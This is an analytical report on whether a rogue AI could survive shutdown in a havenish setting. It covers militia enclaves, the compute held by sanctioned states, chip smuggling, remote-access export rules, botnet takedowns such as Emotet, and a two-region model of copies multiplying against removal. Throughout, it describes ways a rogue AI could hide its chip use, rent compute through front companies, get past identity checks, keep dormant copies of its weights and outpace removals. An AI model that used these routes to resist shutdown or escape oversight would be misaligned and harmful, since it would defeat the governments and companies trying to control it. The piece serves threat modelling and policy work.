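A militia can supply land, guards and some protection from arrest. For most other things, the compounds depended on outsiders who could cut them off. Thailand sold the electricity, an American company controlled the satellite service, and the phones, computers and fuel came across borders that other states policed. The bribes in November 2026 were also reportedly in a foreign currency, Thai baht.

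Neighbours and suppliers were slow to use this power. Yatai and the KNA's forerunner set up Shwe Kokko in 2017, nearly eight years before Thailand cut the supplies. Cutting off several supplies together also worked better than cutting off one. A compound that lost its Thai internet connection could switch to satellites, and one that lost grid electricity could run generators until its fuel ran out. A rogue AI there would be in a similar position, and neighbouring countries might not act until it had seriously harmed them or a country that could put pressure on them.

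### Could an enclave house AI hardware?

Scammers need little equipment. On the same day as the Myawaddy raid, soldiers raided houses in Tachileik, another Myanmar border town, and found 32 computers in one and 11 in another (The Thaiger's *Myanmar arrests 26 Thais over alleged illegal gambling work*). An operator can fit that many laptops into a van and replace them at almost any electronics shop. If the power fails, laptops and phones can run for a few hours on their batteries.

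A large AI model needs chips that are harder to obtain and keep running than desktop computers, though a small installation might be feasible. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as a hundred desktop computers at 100 watts each, so a compound with power for 2,900 computers could run a few such servers. Cooling them would be harder than powering them, because the climate is hot and humid and each server releases from a single cabinet as much heat as a hundred desktops spread over several rooms. If the air conditioning failed, the server would have to shut down within minutes. A hall with hundreds of servers would need its own electrical substation and cooling plant, which would take months to build and be hard to hide.

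Internet service might be less of a problem. An agent that works mostly with text sends and receives little data, so a satellite link could carry its traffic. Copying the 600-gigabyte model described earlier would take about 13 hours, assuming a connection of 100 megabits per second.

Spare parts would be a bigger problem. An operator can replace a worker's broken laptop, but a server may stop completely because it needs a power supply or network card that no local shop sells. The agent would also need people who could diagnose the fault. Some may be available, since the Thais arrested in Tachileik reportedly said they had come to work as computer technicians for gambling websites. But running websites is poor preparation for repairing AI servers, and the agent would have to trust whoever made the repairs.

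The Prince Group ran hardware on an industrial scale, though apparently not in a militia enclave. The U.S. Treasury says the group had a bitcoin-mining company in Laos, which sent large quantities of bitcoin to wallets that Chen controlled. Like AI data centres, bitcoin mines need a great deal of electricity and cooling, but their specialised machines cannot run a language model. The example shows that a criminal business in the region could build and operate a large computing site, but it did so through a registered company in a country with a functioning government that could have closed the site.

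The militia sheltering an AI agent might be the greatest danger to it, because the militia could seize the agent's hardware and sell it. Thirty-two second-hand laptops at $300 each are worth under $10,000, so a militia would gain little by stealing them from a tenant who pays every month. Suppose instead that an eight-chip server would fetch $200,000 on the black market and its tenant pays $10,000 a month. The militia's commander would need 20 months of rent to match the sale price. If he expected a raid, a rival's attack or an American reward for handing the server over, he might give it up much sooner. The agent could offer more rent or a share of future earnings, but the commander would still control the server's electricity and physical access to it, and no court would enforce the lease.

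Scattering the servers would reduce the risk from any one commander or raid. The scammers did much the same when they moved from compounds into houses. An agent could put one server in each of several towns, but every site would need power, cooling, a technician and someone to protect it. A few servers might survive this way for months or years. An enclave would probably be too small and too unreliable for an agent that wanted to run thousands of copies.

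### Hiring people and identities instead

The enclaves may be more useful to an agent for their people than as a place for its hardware. North Korea already pays foreigners to lend their identities and open accounts for its remote workers, and an agent would need similar help. Scam operations have staff who speak many languages, can appear on video calls and know how to use false profiles. UNODC found signs that these operations were also trying to recruit workers from Europe and North America.

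Like the people Conti hired to phone its victims, such recruits might not know whom they were working for. The Myanmar suspects arrested in Tachileik had answered online job advertisements. They posed as women on social media, collected intimate pictures and blackmailed the men who had sent them. When a victim agreed to pay, the worker asked a supervisor for a payment QR code and kept 18 per cent of the money. A chatbot could send the code as well as a human supervisor could. The arrangement worked with a handful of people and cheap computers.

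Online marketplaces already sell many of these services to outsiders. OCCRP's *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High* describes Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian platform later renamed Haowang Guarantee, as a "one-stop shop" for fraud tools and money laundering. The platform handled an estimated $24 billion in transactions in four years. An agent with cryptocurrency could buy from such a platform from anywhere, without needing to negotiate with a militia.

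Governments have also begun to target the marketplaces. Britain sanctioned one, Xinbi, in March 2026, and the U.S. Treasury later acted against illicit marketplaces too. Sellers can move to another platform, but each move loses them customers and gives investigators a chance to identify them.

AI may also reduce the demand for these workers. Criminal groups in the region already use it to translate messages, write convincing approaches to targets, and change faces and voices during live calls. A capable agent could do all of this itself, and would mainly need people for tasks that require a real face, a valid passport or a visit to a bank.

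## How much computing power could a rogue AI use in a non-cooperating state?

A militia might keep a few AI servers running on land it controls, while a government with its own power stations and police could protect thousands if it could get the chips. One copy of a very large model needs about 16 chips, so many states could probably host a handful of copies. Hosting hundreds would be harder, because AI chips are scarce in countries that the United States refuses to supply, and the governments and companies there want them for their own work.

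### How many copies could one site run?

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, needs 1,050 gigabytes to store them at one byte each. An eight-chip server with 141 gigabytes of memory per chip holds 1,128 gigabytes, so the weights would fit with 78 gigabytes to spare. That is too little for serious work, because the model also needs memory to keep track of what it has read and written in each task. A second server raises the spare memory to about 1,200 gigabytes, so two servers per copy is a more realistic allowance. Two servers with older 80-gigabyte chips could also run the model, but with only 230 gigabytes to spare.

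Suppose also that each server draws 13 kilowatts, including cooling. A site with a 10-megawatt supply could then power about 770 servers, which would contain roughly 6,160 chips and run about 385 copies of the model.

Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, allow a rough check of the 13 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so 13 kilowatts would cover eight chips rated at about 810 watts each. Epoch also counts the world's chips in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million, needing over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. If 670 watts is a better figure for a chip's rated power, the site could hold about 930 servers.

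Each copy can serve several agents at once, because the chips process text for many of them at the same time. If an agent needs 20 gigabytes of working memory, two servers have room for about 60 agents, though they would probably slow one another down. At a more cautious ten agents per copy, the site could support 3,850 agents. Running 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as about 16,000 office workers on 40-hour weeks. By comparison, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted at most 3,200 North Korean IT workers. Agents that got stuck or ran out of paid work would produce much less than these hours suggest.

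Smaller models would allow more copies on the same site:

| Parameters, at one byte each | Memory for weights | Hardware per copy | Copies on a 10 MW site |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | Two servers | 385 |
| 600 billion | 600 GB | One server | 770 |
| 100 billion | 100 GB | One chip | 6,160 |

The smallest model allows 16 times as many copies as the largest, but each copy would be less capable. If one copy couldn't break into a well-defended company or finish a programming job, running more copies might not help much.

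In METR's rogue-replication scenario, agents could eventually do the work of millions of people. Matching the hours of one million office workers with the largest model would take about 380,000 chips and 620 megawatts if each copy served ten agents. If each copy could serve 50 agents, it would take 76,000 chips and 124 megawatts. A single copy draws 26 kilowatts. A haven could therefore keep one agent running with far less hardware than it would need to run a large workforce of agents.

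### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. Russia, Iran and North Korea probably have only a small part of that, because Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states are also in this group.

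The three countries' shares are small, but none is known with any precision. Epoch's shares come from customs and production data, and a good estimate for these countries would also have to include chips not declared at customs. Even a tiny share could matter. The 6,160 chips on the 10-megawatt site are about 0.04 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. For illustration, a country with 0.1 per cent of that total could fill two such sites. A country with 0.01 per cent would have 1,500 H100-equivalents, enough for about 90 copies of the largest model if it used them for nothing else.

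American export controls make it hard for these countries to buy chips legally. The controls date from October 2022, and a revision that took effect in November 2023 extended them to more countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the United States by default refuses licences for advanced AI chips going to Macau or to countries in Country Group D:5, which in 2023 included Russia, Iran, North Korea, China, Myanmar and Cambodia. A company can't avoid the controls by opening a foreign branch, because a company with its headquarters in one of these countries needs a licence even if it receives the chips somewhere else. The US Commerce Department confirmed this in guidance from May 2026, described in Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

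Electricity and buildings are easier to find than chips. A former bitcoin mine, for example, might already have a 10-megawatt connection and some cooling. Mining machines can't run a language model, so the new owner would have to replace them with 770 AI servers and adapt the building. At the black-market price of $200,000 per server assumed earlier, the servers would cost about $154 million. North Korea stole roughly ten times as much from Bybit, so the price alone would not necessarily stop a government from building such a site, but it would still have to find somebody willing to sell it thousands of restricted chips.

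### Why China is different

China has far more compute than a rogue AI would need. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, enough to run 125,000 copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model if every chip had enough memory and was used only for that.

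A more recent estimate is much higher. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, or about a fifth of China's supply. This implies a total of around 6 million, or 4.8 million without the rented chips. Growth during 2026 may explain part of the difference from Epoch's figure. But ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third as recently as April, and it describes its numbers as "illustrative, not gospel".

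The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower-bound estimates, because the data cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its infrastructure.

China's own chips add relatively little computing power. Epoch expects Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

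China could in principle sell Huawei chips to Russia or Iran, which would help those countries get around American controls. But Chinese companies are renting and smuggling foreign chips to meet their own needs, so any large sale would leave them with less computing power.

The United States has also relaxed some of its export controls for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. The change covers only China and Macau, so legal imports could increase China's supply without increasing that of Russia, Iran or North Korea.

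### Could smugglers supply a smaller haven?

Smuggling to China shows that large numbers of chips can get past export controls, but nobody knows exactly how many. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. The estimate is based mostly on public indictments and journalism, and it counts only hardware that physically entered the country. Its median is somewhat higher than estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by CNAS, contains an updated plan for preventing smuggling.

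In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but it could have other explanations, such as different ways of recording where a shipment came from.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny fraction of Epoch's estimate. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the true volume, because its analysis covered only six months of government records and counted only chips named in them.

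Even $13.4 million would buy 67 servers at the earlier price, enough to run 33 copies of the largest model. A rogue AI's supplier could therefore operate on a much smaller scale than the trade that serves China, and might need only a few shipments that nobody checked carefully.

But all of this evidence concerns China, whose technology companies can spend billions of dollars on chips. A middleman who already has such customers may see little reason to sell 16 chips to an anonymous buyer in Iran. The buyer might have to pay more or accept older hardware, and couldn't turn to the manufacturer if the chips arrived broken. North Korea's government has experience with foreign brokers and could vouch for the payment, so it would probably find chips more easily than an agent acting alone.

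Smuggled chips might suit a rogue AI because their owner has already tried to hide them from American investigators and may not want to answer questions about who uses them. However, breaking American export law is not necessarily a crime in the country where the chips end up. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports the recent discovery of restricted Nvidia B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom, a large state-owned company. Chips like these may be closely supervised within China even if they are hidden from the United States.

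### Renting chips in another country

A company in China or Russia may not need to import chips if it can rent them abroad and use them over the internet. The 2023 US export rules barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" in China, but it was unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet the demand.

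On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives a company based or ultimately owned in a D:5 country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their workloads, and it covers access through an intermediary. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

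ChinaTalk converts the limit to about 760 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar calculation of about 750 H100s or H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is compatible with ChinaTalk's figure because newer chips are faster.

A rogue AI would have plenty of computing power with 760 chips. With 141 gigabytes of memory each, the chips could run 47 copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model or 95 copies of the 600-billion-parameter one. A front company in Moscow could rent enough chips for several copies without coming near the limit. The company would still have to get past sanctions checks and the data centre's customer checks. A data centre that could not answer its supplier's questions about its customers might have trouble getting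 more chips.

The limit makes more sense for the rule's main purpose of slowing Chinese companies' development of advanced models. ChinaTalk measures the effect by how much the rule delays the companies' access to clusters of more than 2,000 chips, since training the most advanced models requires large clusters. A rogue AI running an existing model doesn't need a large cluster. It could use a few servers in each of several buildings, as long as the chips running any one copy were connected by fast links.

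The rule may also be hard to enforce. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to say its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. The Senate version would cover users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Commerce now claims that its existing powers are enough and that the restriction has applied since 2023. A data centre company facing penalties could try to challenge that claim in court.

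Ryan Fedasiuk, a technology policy researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, called the rule an important step but said everything would depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk warns that an exemption for systems that recommend videos or products could become a large loophole. It adds that the rule currently doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

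A haven would give a rogue AI little protection on these rented chips. If the AI's front company was in Russia but its servers were in Malaysia, Malaysian police could seize the servers without asking Moscow. The Malaysian trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which could make unusual activity easier to find. The AI might try to compensate by spreading itself over many countries, but having a Russian front company would not make any of those rentals safer.

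The rule could also reduce the computing power available inside China. If Chinese companies lose access to chips abroad, they will compete harder for those at home. Computing power might then become more expensive for a rogue AI, and the chips' owners might watch how they are used more carefully.

### How could an agent get hold of the chips?

A country's total compute is a poor measure of how much a rogue AI could use there, because nearly every chip already has an owner. The AI would have to use chips without the owner's knowledge, pay for them, or persuade a government to provide them.

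An agent that broke in and used chips secretly would not have to pay for them or reveal itself to the host government. But one copy of the largest model would occupy 16 chips all day, which is 1.6 per cent of the capacity of a company with 1,000 chips. The company's engineers might blame the loss on faulty hardware for a while, but ten copies would take 16 per cent, and customers would probably start to complain. An agent could stay hidden longer with a smaller model that needed one chip and ran mainly at night.

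China offers a rogue AI more hiding places because it has so many chips. One large copy would use less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of them, even on the lower estimate of the total. Data centre staff could still notice the copy, because they monitor their own machines rather than the national total. In a country with only a few AI data centres, operators would have fewer chips to check, and each chip would matter more to them.

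Paying for compute would let an agent run continuously without avoiding the building's engineers. At $3 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier, one large copy would cost about $420,000 a year. If it served ten agents, each would have to earn $42,000 a year to cover the chips. North Korean IT workers abroad earn around $120,000 a year on average, so agents that could do similar work at similar rates would make a comfortable profit. But if pay fell as far as Hyperdimensional predicts, they might no longer cover their costs. Scarcity in a haven could also double the hourly price, and each agent would then have to earn $84,000 a year.

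The agent would also need a provider willing to rent it computing power. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch, and they would presumably close a rogue agent's account if they identified it. A local provider in Russia or Iran might be more willing to serve it, but would probably have far fewer chips. A government ministry could also demand those servers at short notice, and the agent, with no legal identity, would be in a weak position to object.

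A government could give an agent much more compute than the agent could steal or rent. It could set aside a 10-megawatt site, find a way to import the chips and tell the police not to interfere. But in a country with 15,000 H100-equivalents, the site's 6,160 chips would be about two-fifths of the supply, and the army, the intelligence services and local companies would have reasons to want them. Giving them to the agent would make little sense unless it could do something that an open-weight model on the same machines could not, such as breaking into targets that had defeated the government's own hackers.

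A smaller grant of computing power is easier to imagine. An intelligence service might give a rogue AI two servers for a trial and add more if the results were good, though the AI would risk having its weights copied.

The amount of compute a haven can offer will also change quickly. New global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. As large companies replace their older chips, some of those chips could reach countries that cannot buy new ones, making a modest rogue operation cheaper. Meanwhile, the companies and governments trying to stop it would have much more compute of their own. A site that kept the same 6,160 chips for three years could still run its 385 copies, but the amount of new compute sold each quarter would grow about sixteenfold in that time if the present trend continued.

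## Does a rogue AI need a haven if it can spread across many countries?

A rogue AI that could rent chips almost anywhere might have little need for a protective government. If German police shut down one copy, copies in Brazil and Canada could keep running and set up a replacement. A haven becomes essential only when authorities shut down copies faster than the remaining ones can replace them.

Nobody has measured either rate, because nobody has publicly documented a population of rogue AIs. The closest precedents are botnets, networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. Police have dismantled several large botnets, some of which later came back.

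### No single plug to pull

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they all ran on its own machines. Copies scattered over several countries would take much longer to stop. Investigators would have to notice each copy among thousands of legitimate AI programs, locate its machine, and persuade the owner or the local police to act before the copy moved. METR expected authorities to find this impractical if the agents stayed hidden.

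Shutting down every copy of a rogue AI quickly becomes harder as the number of sites grows. Suppose copies run at 40 sites, and the authorities raid them all on the same day with a 90 per cent chance of success at each. On average four sites survive, and the chance of clearing all 40 is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance at each site, the chance of clearing them all is only about two in three. A single surviving copy with some money might be able to start again.

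This calculation assumes that each raid succeeds or fails independently. If all the copies shared a payment account or a distinctive piece of software, finding one copy might expose the rest.

Ordinary businesses spread their data around for similar reasons. CNAS (2026) argues that cloud services distributed over several countries can survive shocks that a system in a single jurisdiction cannot. It cites a 2021 fire in Strasbourg that destroyed the data of thousands of customers of the French company OVH, and Iranian strikes that disabled two of Amazon's three data-centre sites in the United Arab Emirates. An AI that kept every copy of itself in one haven would run the same risk.

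However, CNAS notes that large American cloud companies usually provide these distributed services. A company with data centres in 30 countries can close a customer's account in all of them at once. A rogue AI would therefore have to spread its copies across many owners as well as many countries.

Some developers are trying to build agents with this kind of independence. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, make their own payments and run on networks that pool equipment from many owners, so they need no single person's permission to keep going. Some run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read, although the owner can still unplug the machine.

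These networks are also small. Hyperbolic, a marketplace that accepts cryptocurrency, has advertised hundreds of H100 chips. An agent that rented 500 of them could run about 31 copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model.

Hayum's report on sovereign agents still warns that nobody could stop such agents if they built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, according to Digi24. It advises the United States to prepare for prevention to fail and to limit what the agents could then do. The warning depends heavily on the infrastructure being untraceable, because police can dismantle a decentralised network if they can find its parts.

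Lawful agents already raise a milder version of the problem. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can stop every agent in a system it runs alone, but that on the open internet no central authority governs the agents and some failures are beyond any one organisation's control. Their examples include populations of agents that replicate and capture shared infrastructure. Their analysis assumes that an organisation is responsible for at least one of the agents involved, which would not be true of an ownerless population.

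### The cost of replacing lost copies

An AI needs chips to spread, and a few large American companies own most of them. These companies check their customers' payment details, watch for unusual use and respond to court orders. RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025, found that many agents could navigate cloud providers' sites but struggled to get past identity checks. Today's agents are more capable and might do better, especially with a person's help. Smaller providers can also be less strict. At least one customer has described renting three eight-chip servers without an identity check.

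An agent could instead steal access to a company's cloud account. It would pay nothing, but the provider might notice a sudden jump in use, or the company might notice the bill, and either could end the access at once. An agent that relied on stolen accounts would have to keep breaking into new ones.

Ordinary malware spreads much more easily than a large AI model would. The main program of the WannaCry ransomware took up about 3.6 megabytes and ran on normal office computers. A 600-gigabyte model is more than 160,000 times larger. An agent could in principle split a model across many hacked gaming computers, which contain suitable chips, but their slow and unreliable connections would limit how well the model ran. Researchers have done only limited theoretical work on botnets that run AI.

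An attacker who uses an AI company's own service is easier to stop. Claude did most of the tactical work in the Chinese campaign of 2025, but Anthropic detected the activity within about ten days and banned the accounts. An agent with its own copy of the weights would avoid this monitoring, and a firm that only rents out chips sees much less of what its customers do.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, each on 16 chips, and the authorities remove 15 per cent of them a day. To stay the same size, it must find another 2,400 chips every day, using names that providers don't yet associate with it. At $3 per chip per hour, the 1,000 copies would also cost about $420 million a year to run, roughly a fifth of what North Korea stole in cryptocurrency in 2025. A larger population would be easier to find, because it would make more payments, deal with more people and probably commit more crimes.

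### What survived the Emotet takedown

Emotet was malware that spread mainly through email attachments. Its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, who stole data or installed ransomware. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* cites the FBI's count of about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

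The Emotet botnet had several hundred servers around the world, some of which helped protect it against takedowns, according to Europol, quoted in Information Age's *Police take down infamous Emotet botnet*. Spreading the servers out did not protect them once enough countries acted together. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of Emotet's infrastructure in a coordinated operation, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

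Police also arrested two people. On 25 April, German police used the captured infrastructure to send infected machines a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT. The machines accepted the module because it came through the channel that normally sent their commands.

A few leftover emails appeared in the following weeks, and then Emotet was quiet for most of the year. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reported new activity on 15 November. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) dates the return to 14 November and reports about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries by early March 2022. That is about 8 per cent of the FBI's earlier figure, although the two counts cover different periods and used different methods.

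The new infections began with another botnet, TrickBot. Cisco Talos saw TrickBot's control servers order TrickBot-infected machines to download and run the new Emotet. Previously, Emotet had installed TrickBot. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that Emotet's operators sent no spam of their own at first and relied on the TrickBot gang to get started.

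Microsoft led an operation to destroy TrickBot in October 2020, but SiliconANGLE (2021) reports that this botnet also came back. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries after the operation.

Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought that Conti's operators had greatly influenced Emotet's return, because Emotet used to help them break into companies. By tolerating Conti, Russia had therefore helped preserve people with the skills and motive to rebuild Emotet. The haven did not need to contain much hardware, because the infected machines these people used were spread over most of the world.

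The takedown of Lumma, a Russian password-stealing program, also destroyed much of the infrastructure but did not reach the people who could rebuild it. In May 2025, Microsoft and police in several countries seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains that Lumma used. The developer claimed that police had also broken into the main server remotely and wiped it, because its location prevented them from seizing it. Nobody arrested him, and within about two months Lumma was nearly as active as before, with some of its hosting moved to a Russian company.

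A rogue AI could be harder for police to take over than these botnets, but more expensive to run. Emotet's machines took orders from central servers, so police could capture the servers and send their own orders. Full copies of an AI could make their own decisions, and some of the agents at Hugging Face signed their messages, so police who captured one copy might not be able to command the others. But Emotet ran for free on its victims' computers, whereas a large AI model would need a steady supply of expensive chips. A few servers in a haven could send out new copies of the AI, as TrickBot and its operators did for Emotet, so the haven would not have to protect any people.

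### A model with two regions

A simple model shows how much difference such a source could make. All its numbers are for illustration only. The world has two regions: cooperating countries, where the authorities remove copies, and a haven, where they don't. Let *N* be the number of copies running in the cooperating countries. These copies multiply at a rate *g* per day, and the authorities remove them at a rate *r* per day. The haven has room for *K* copies and each day sends out new ones equal to a fraction *m* of that number. Sending them out does not shrink the haven's population, because copying leaves the original in place. The daily change in the outside population is then:

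change in *N* = (*g* − *r*)*N* + *mK*

Suppose *g* is 0.05, *r* is 0.15, *m* is 0.01 and *K* is 10,000. The haven sends out 100 copies a day. If there are 1,000 copies outside, they make another 50 a day, and the authorities remove 150. Additions and removals are equal, so the outside population stays at 1,000. In general, when *r* is greater than *g*, the outside population settles at *mK*/(*r* − *g*).

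If the haven closes, the copies outside it can't replace their losses. On average, each lasts a little under seven days and makes only a third of a new copy in that time. The population halves about every seven days, so 1,000 copies would shrink to about one after 69 days.

A big raid on the outside copies would not have the same effect. If the authorities removed all 1,000 in one day and then went back to their usual rate, the population would grow back from the haven to 500 in a week and 950 in a month. Emotet took longer to return because nobody began rebuilding it for ten months.

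The result depends heavily on the gap between *r* and *g*. In the table below, *g*, *m* and *K* stay the same and only the removal rate changes.

| Removed per day | Average life of an outside copy | Outside population with the haven open | What happens after the haven closes |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4% | 25 days | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 6% | 17 days | 10,000 | Halves every 69 days |
| 10% | 10 days | 2,000 | Halves every 14 days |
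| 15% | 7 days | 1,000 | Halves every 7 days |
| 50% | 2 days | 222 | Halves every 1.5 days |

If every provider took as long as Anthropic did to detect the Chinese campaign, the removal rate would be about 10 per cent. Lowering the rate to 6 per cent would leave five times as many copies outside the haven while it stayed open. Good enforcement in cooperating countries therefore reduces the damage a haven can do, even if nobody can act against the haven itself.

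When *g* is greater than *r*, closing the haven no longer makes the population die out. Suppose *g* is 0.15, *r* is 0.05, and 100 copies are already outside. Without new copies from the haven, they would double every seven days and reach 10,000 in about 46 days. If the haven sent out 100 more a day, they would reach that number in 23 days. If the authorities closed the haven then, the 10,000 copies would keep multiplying until they ran short of chips, money or places to hide.

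### How big could the haven be?

A haven with 10,000 copies is a generous assumption. If each copy ran the 1.05-trillion-parameter model on 16 chips, the haven would need 160,000 chips and about 260 megawatts. China has that many chips, but a smaller haven would struggle to get them. A 10-megawatt site could run 385 copies of this model and, at the same rates, would support only about 38 copies outside the haven. A country with only enough chips for 90 copies would support about nine.

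Small models need much less. With one chip per copy, 10,000 copies would fit on a site of about 16 megawatts. But small models might be worse at breaking into companies, earning money and avoiding detection, which would lower *g* and raise *r* in the other countries.

In the main example, the haven also holds 10,000 copies, compared with 1,000 outside. The copies inside could attack foreign companies over the internet from there, as North Korea's hackers do. The outside copies would serve mainly as a backup in case the host state turned against those inside.

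### What the model leaves out

The model counts only running copies. An AI could also store its weights on disks in cooperating countries, where they would use no chips and attract little attention. These dormant copies would be a second source of new infections, and they wouldn't need a protective government. If 500 were stored and 1 per cent of them started running each day, they would supply five new copies a day at first, enough to keep about 50 running at the original rates. The store would halve in 69 days unless the running copies refilled it. Something would have to start each stored copy and find chips for it, and investigators who found the disks could destroy them.

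An AI built on an open-weight model has a backup that nobody can remove, because anyone can download the weights again. The AI would need its own memory, tools and accounts to resume its work, but someone could launch a similar agent even if every copy of the original were gone. As with Emotet, its return might depend more on people who want to rebuild it than on any surviving machine.

Both sides would adapt. The agents could learn which providers close accounts fastest and avoid them, while providers could share signs of infection and remove many copies together. In the main example, the authorities remove 15 per cent of the copies a day. If the agents learned to cut that to 4 per cent, a shrinking population would start to grow, and closing the haven would no longer be enough. The growth rate would probably fall as the population used up the chips that are easiest to rent or steal, and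 removals might rise as more copies drew more attention. A population that grew quickly at first could then level off in cooperating countries, as ordinary cybercrime has, without any haven supporting it.

The two regions could also support each other. If copies abroad earned the money that paid for the haven's chips and electricity, removing those copies would eventually shrink the haven too. The host might also limit how many copies leave the country, since each one that escaped its control could cause it trouble.

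### When does a haven decide the outcome?

A rogue AI would need a haven to survive if cooperating countries could remove its copies faster than they multiplied, and if it had no hidden backups or human allies who could restart it elsewhere. Its copies in those countries would then last only as long as replacements kept arriving from the haven. This seems most likely for a very large model with private weights, because it would need many scarce chips and nobody could download it again.

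A haven matters least for a small open-weight model that can run on common hardware. If agents running on such a model could cover their own costs and cooperating countries were slow to find them, shutting down one protected site would make little difference. Governments would do better to remove the agents faster everywhere or make it harder to obtain chips anonymously.

The evidence suggests that early rogue AIs would have trouble replacing their losses. The agents in the July 2026 attack bought no compute, and laboratory tests of replication have had mixed results. A haven could keep such agents running while they improved themselves or their hosts improved them. Once they could spread without help, closing the haven might no longer stop them.

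Copies scattered across other countries could still be useful to an AI that had lost its haven, even if they were slowly dying out. In the main example, some of the 1,000 copies outside the haven would still be running two months after it closed, and any of them might find another government willing to host it. To prevent this, governments would have to keep removing these copies after the haven closed and watch for new havens.

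## Would a hostile state host rogue AI to hurt its rivals?

A government might shelter a rogue AI because the AI was damaging a rival, but the government could often do similar damage with AI agents it controls. Leaving a rogue AI alone once it is running in the country makes more sense than inviting one in. Nobody has publicly documented a government doing either. The evidence comes from an American crisis exercise, arguments about deterrence and an attack that people carried out with AI agents.

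### What would the host gain?

If an ownerless agent attacked a rival's banks or power companies, its host state would have an unusually credible denial. Privateers carried government licences, and leaked messages exposed the ransomware group Conti's apparent dealings with Russian intelligence. But if nobody in the host's government had ordered the agent's attacks, investigators would find no record of an order.

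The same lack of control would make the attacks less useful. The government could not choose the targets, save an attack for a crisis, or spare a hospital if hitting it might start a war. It would also struggle to use the attacks to win concessions, because it would have to promise to end them in return, and it can only credibly promise that if it can stop the agent.

The host might also want money. At the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the 385 large copies that fit on a 10-megawatt site would pay about $160 million a year in rent, out of which the host would have to pay for chips and electricity. That income would matter to North Korea but very little to China.

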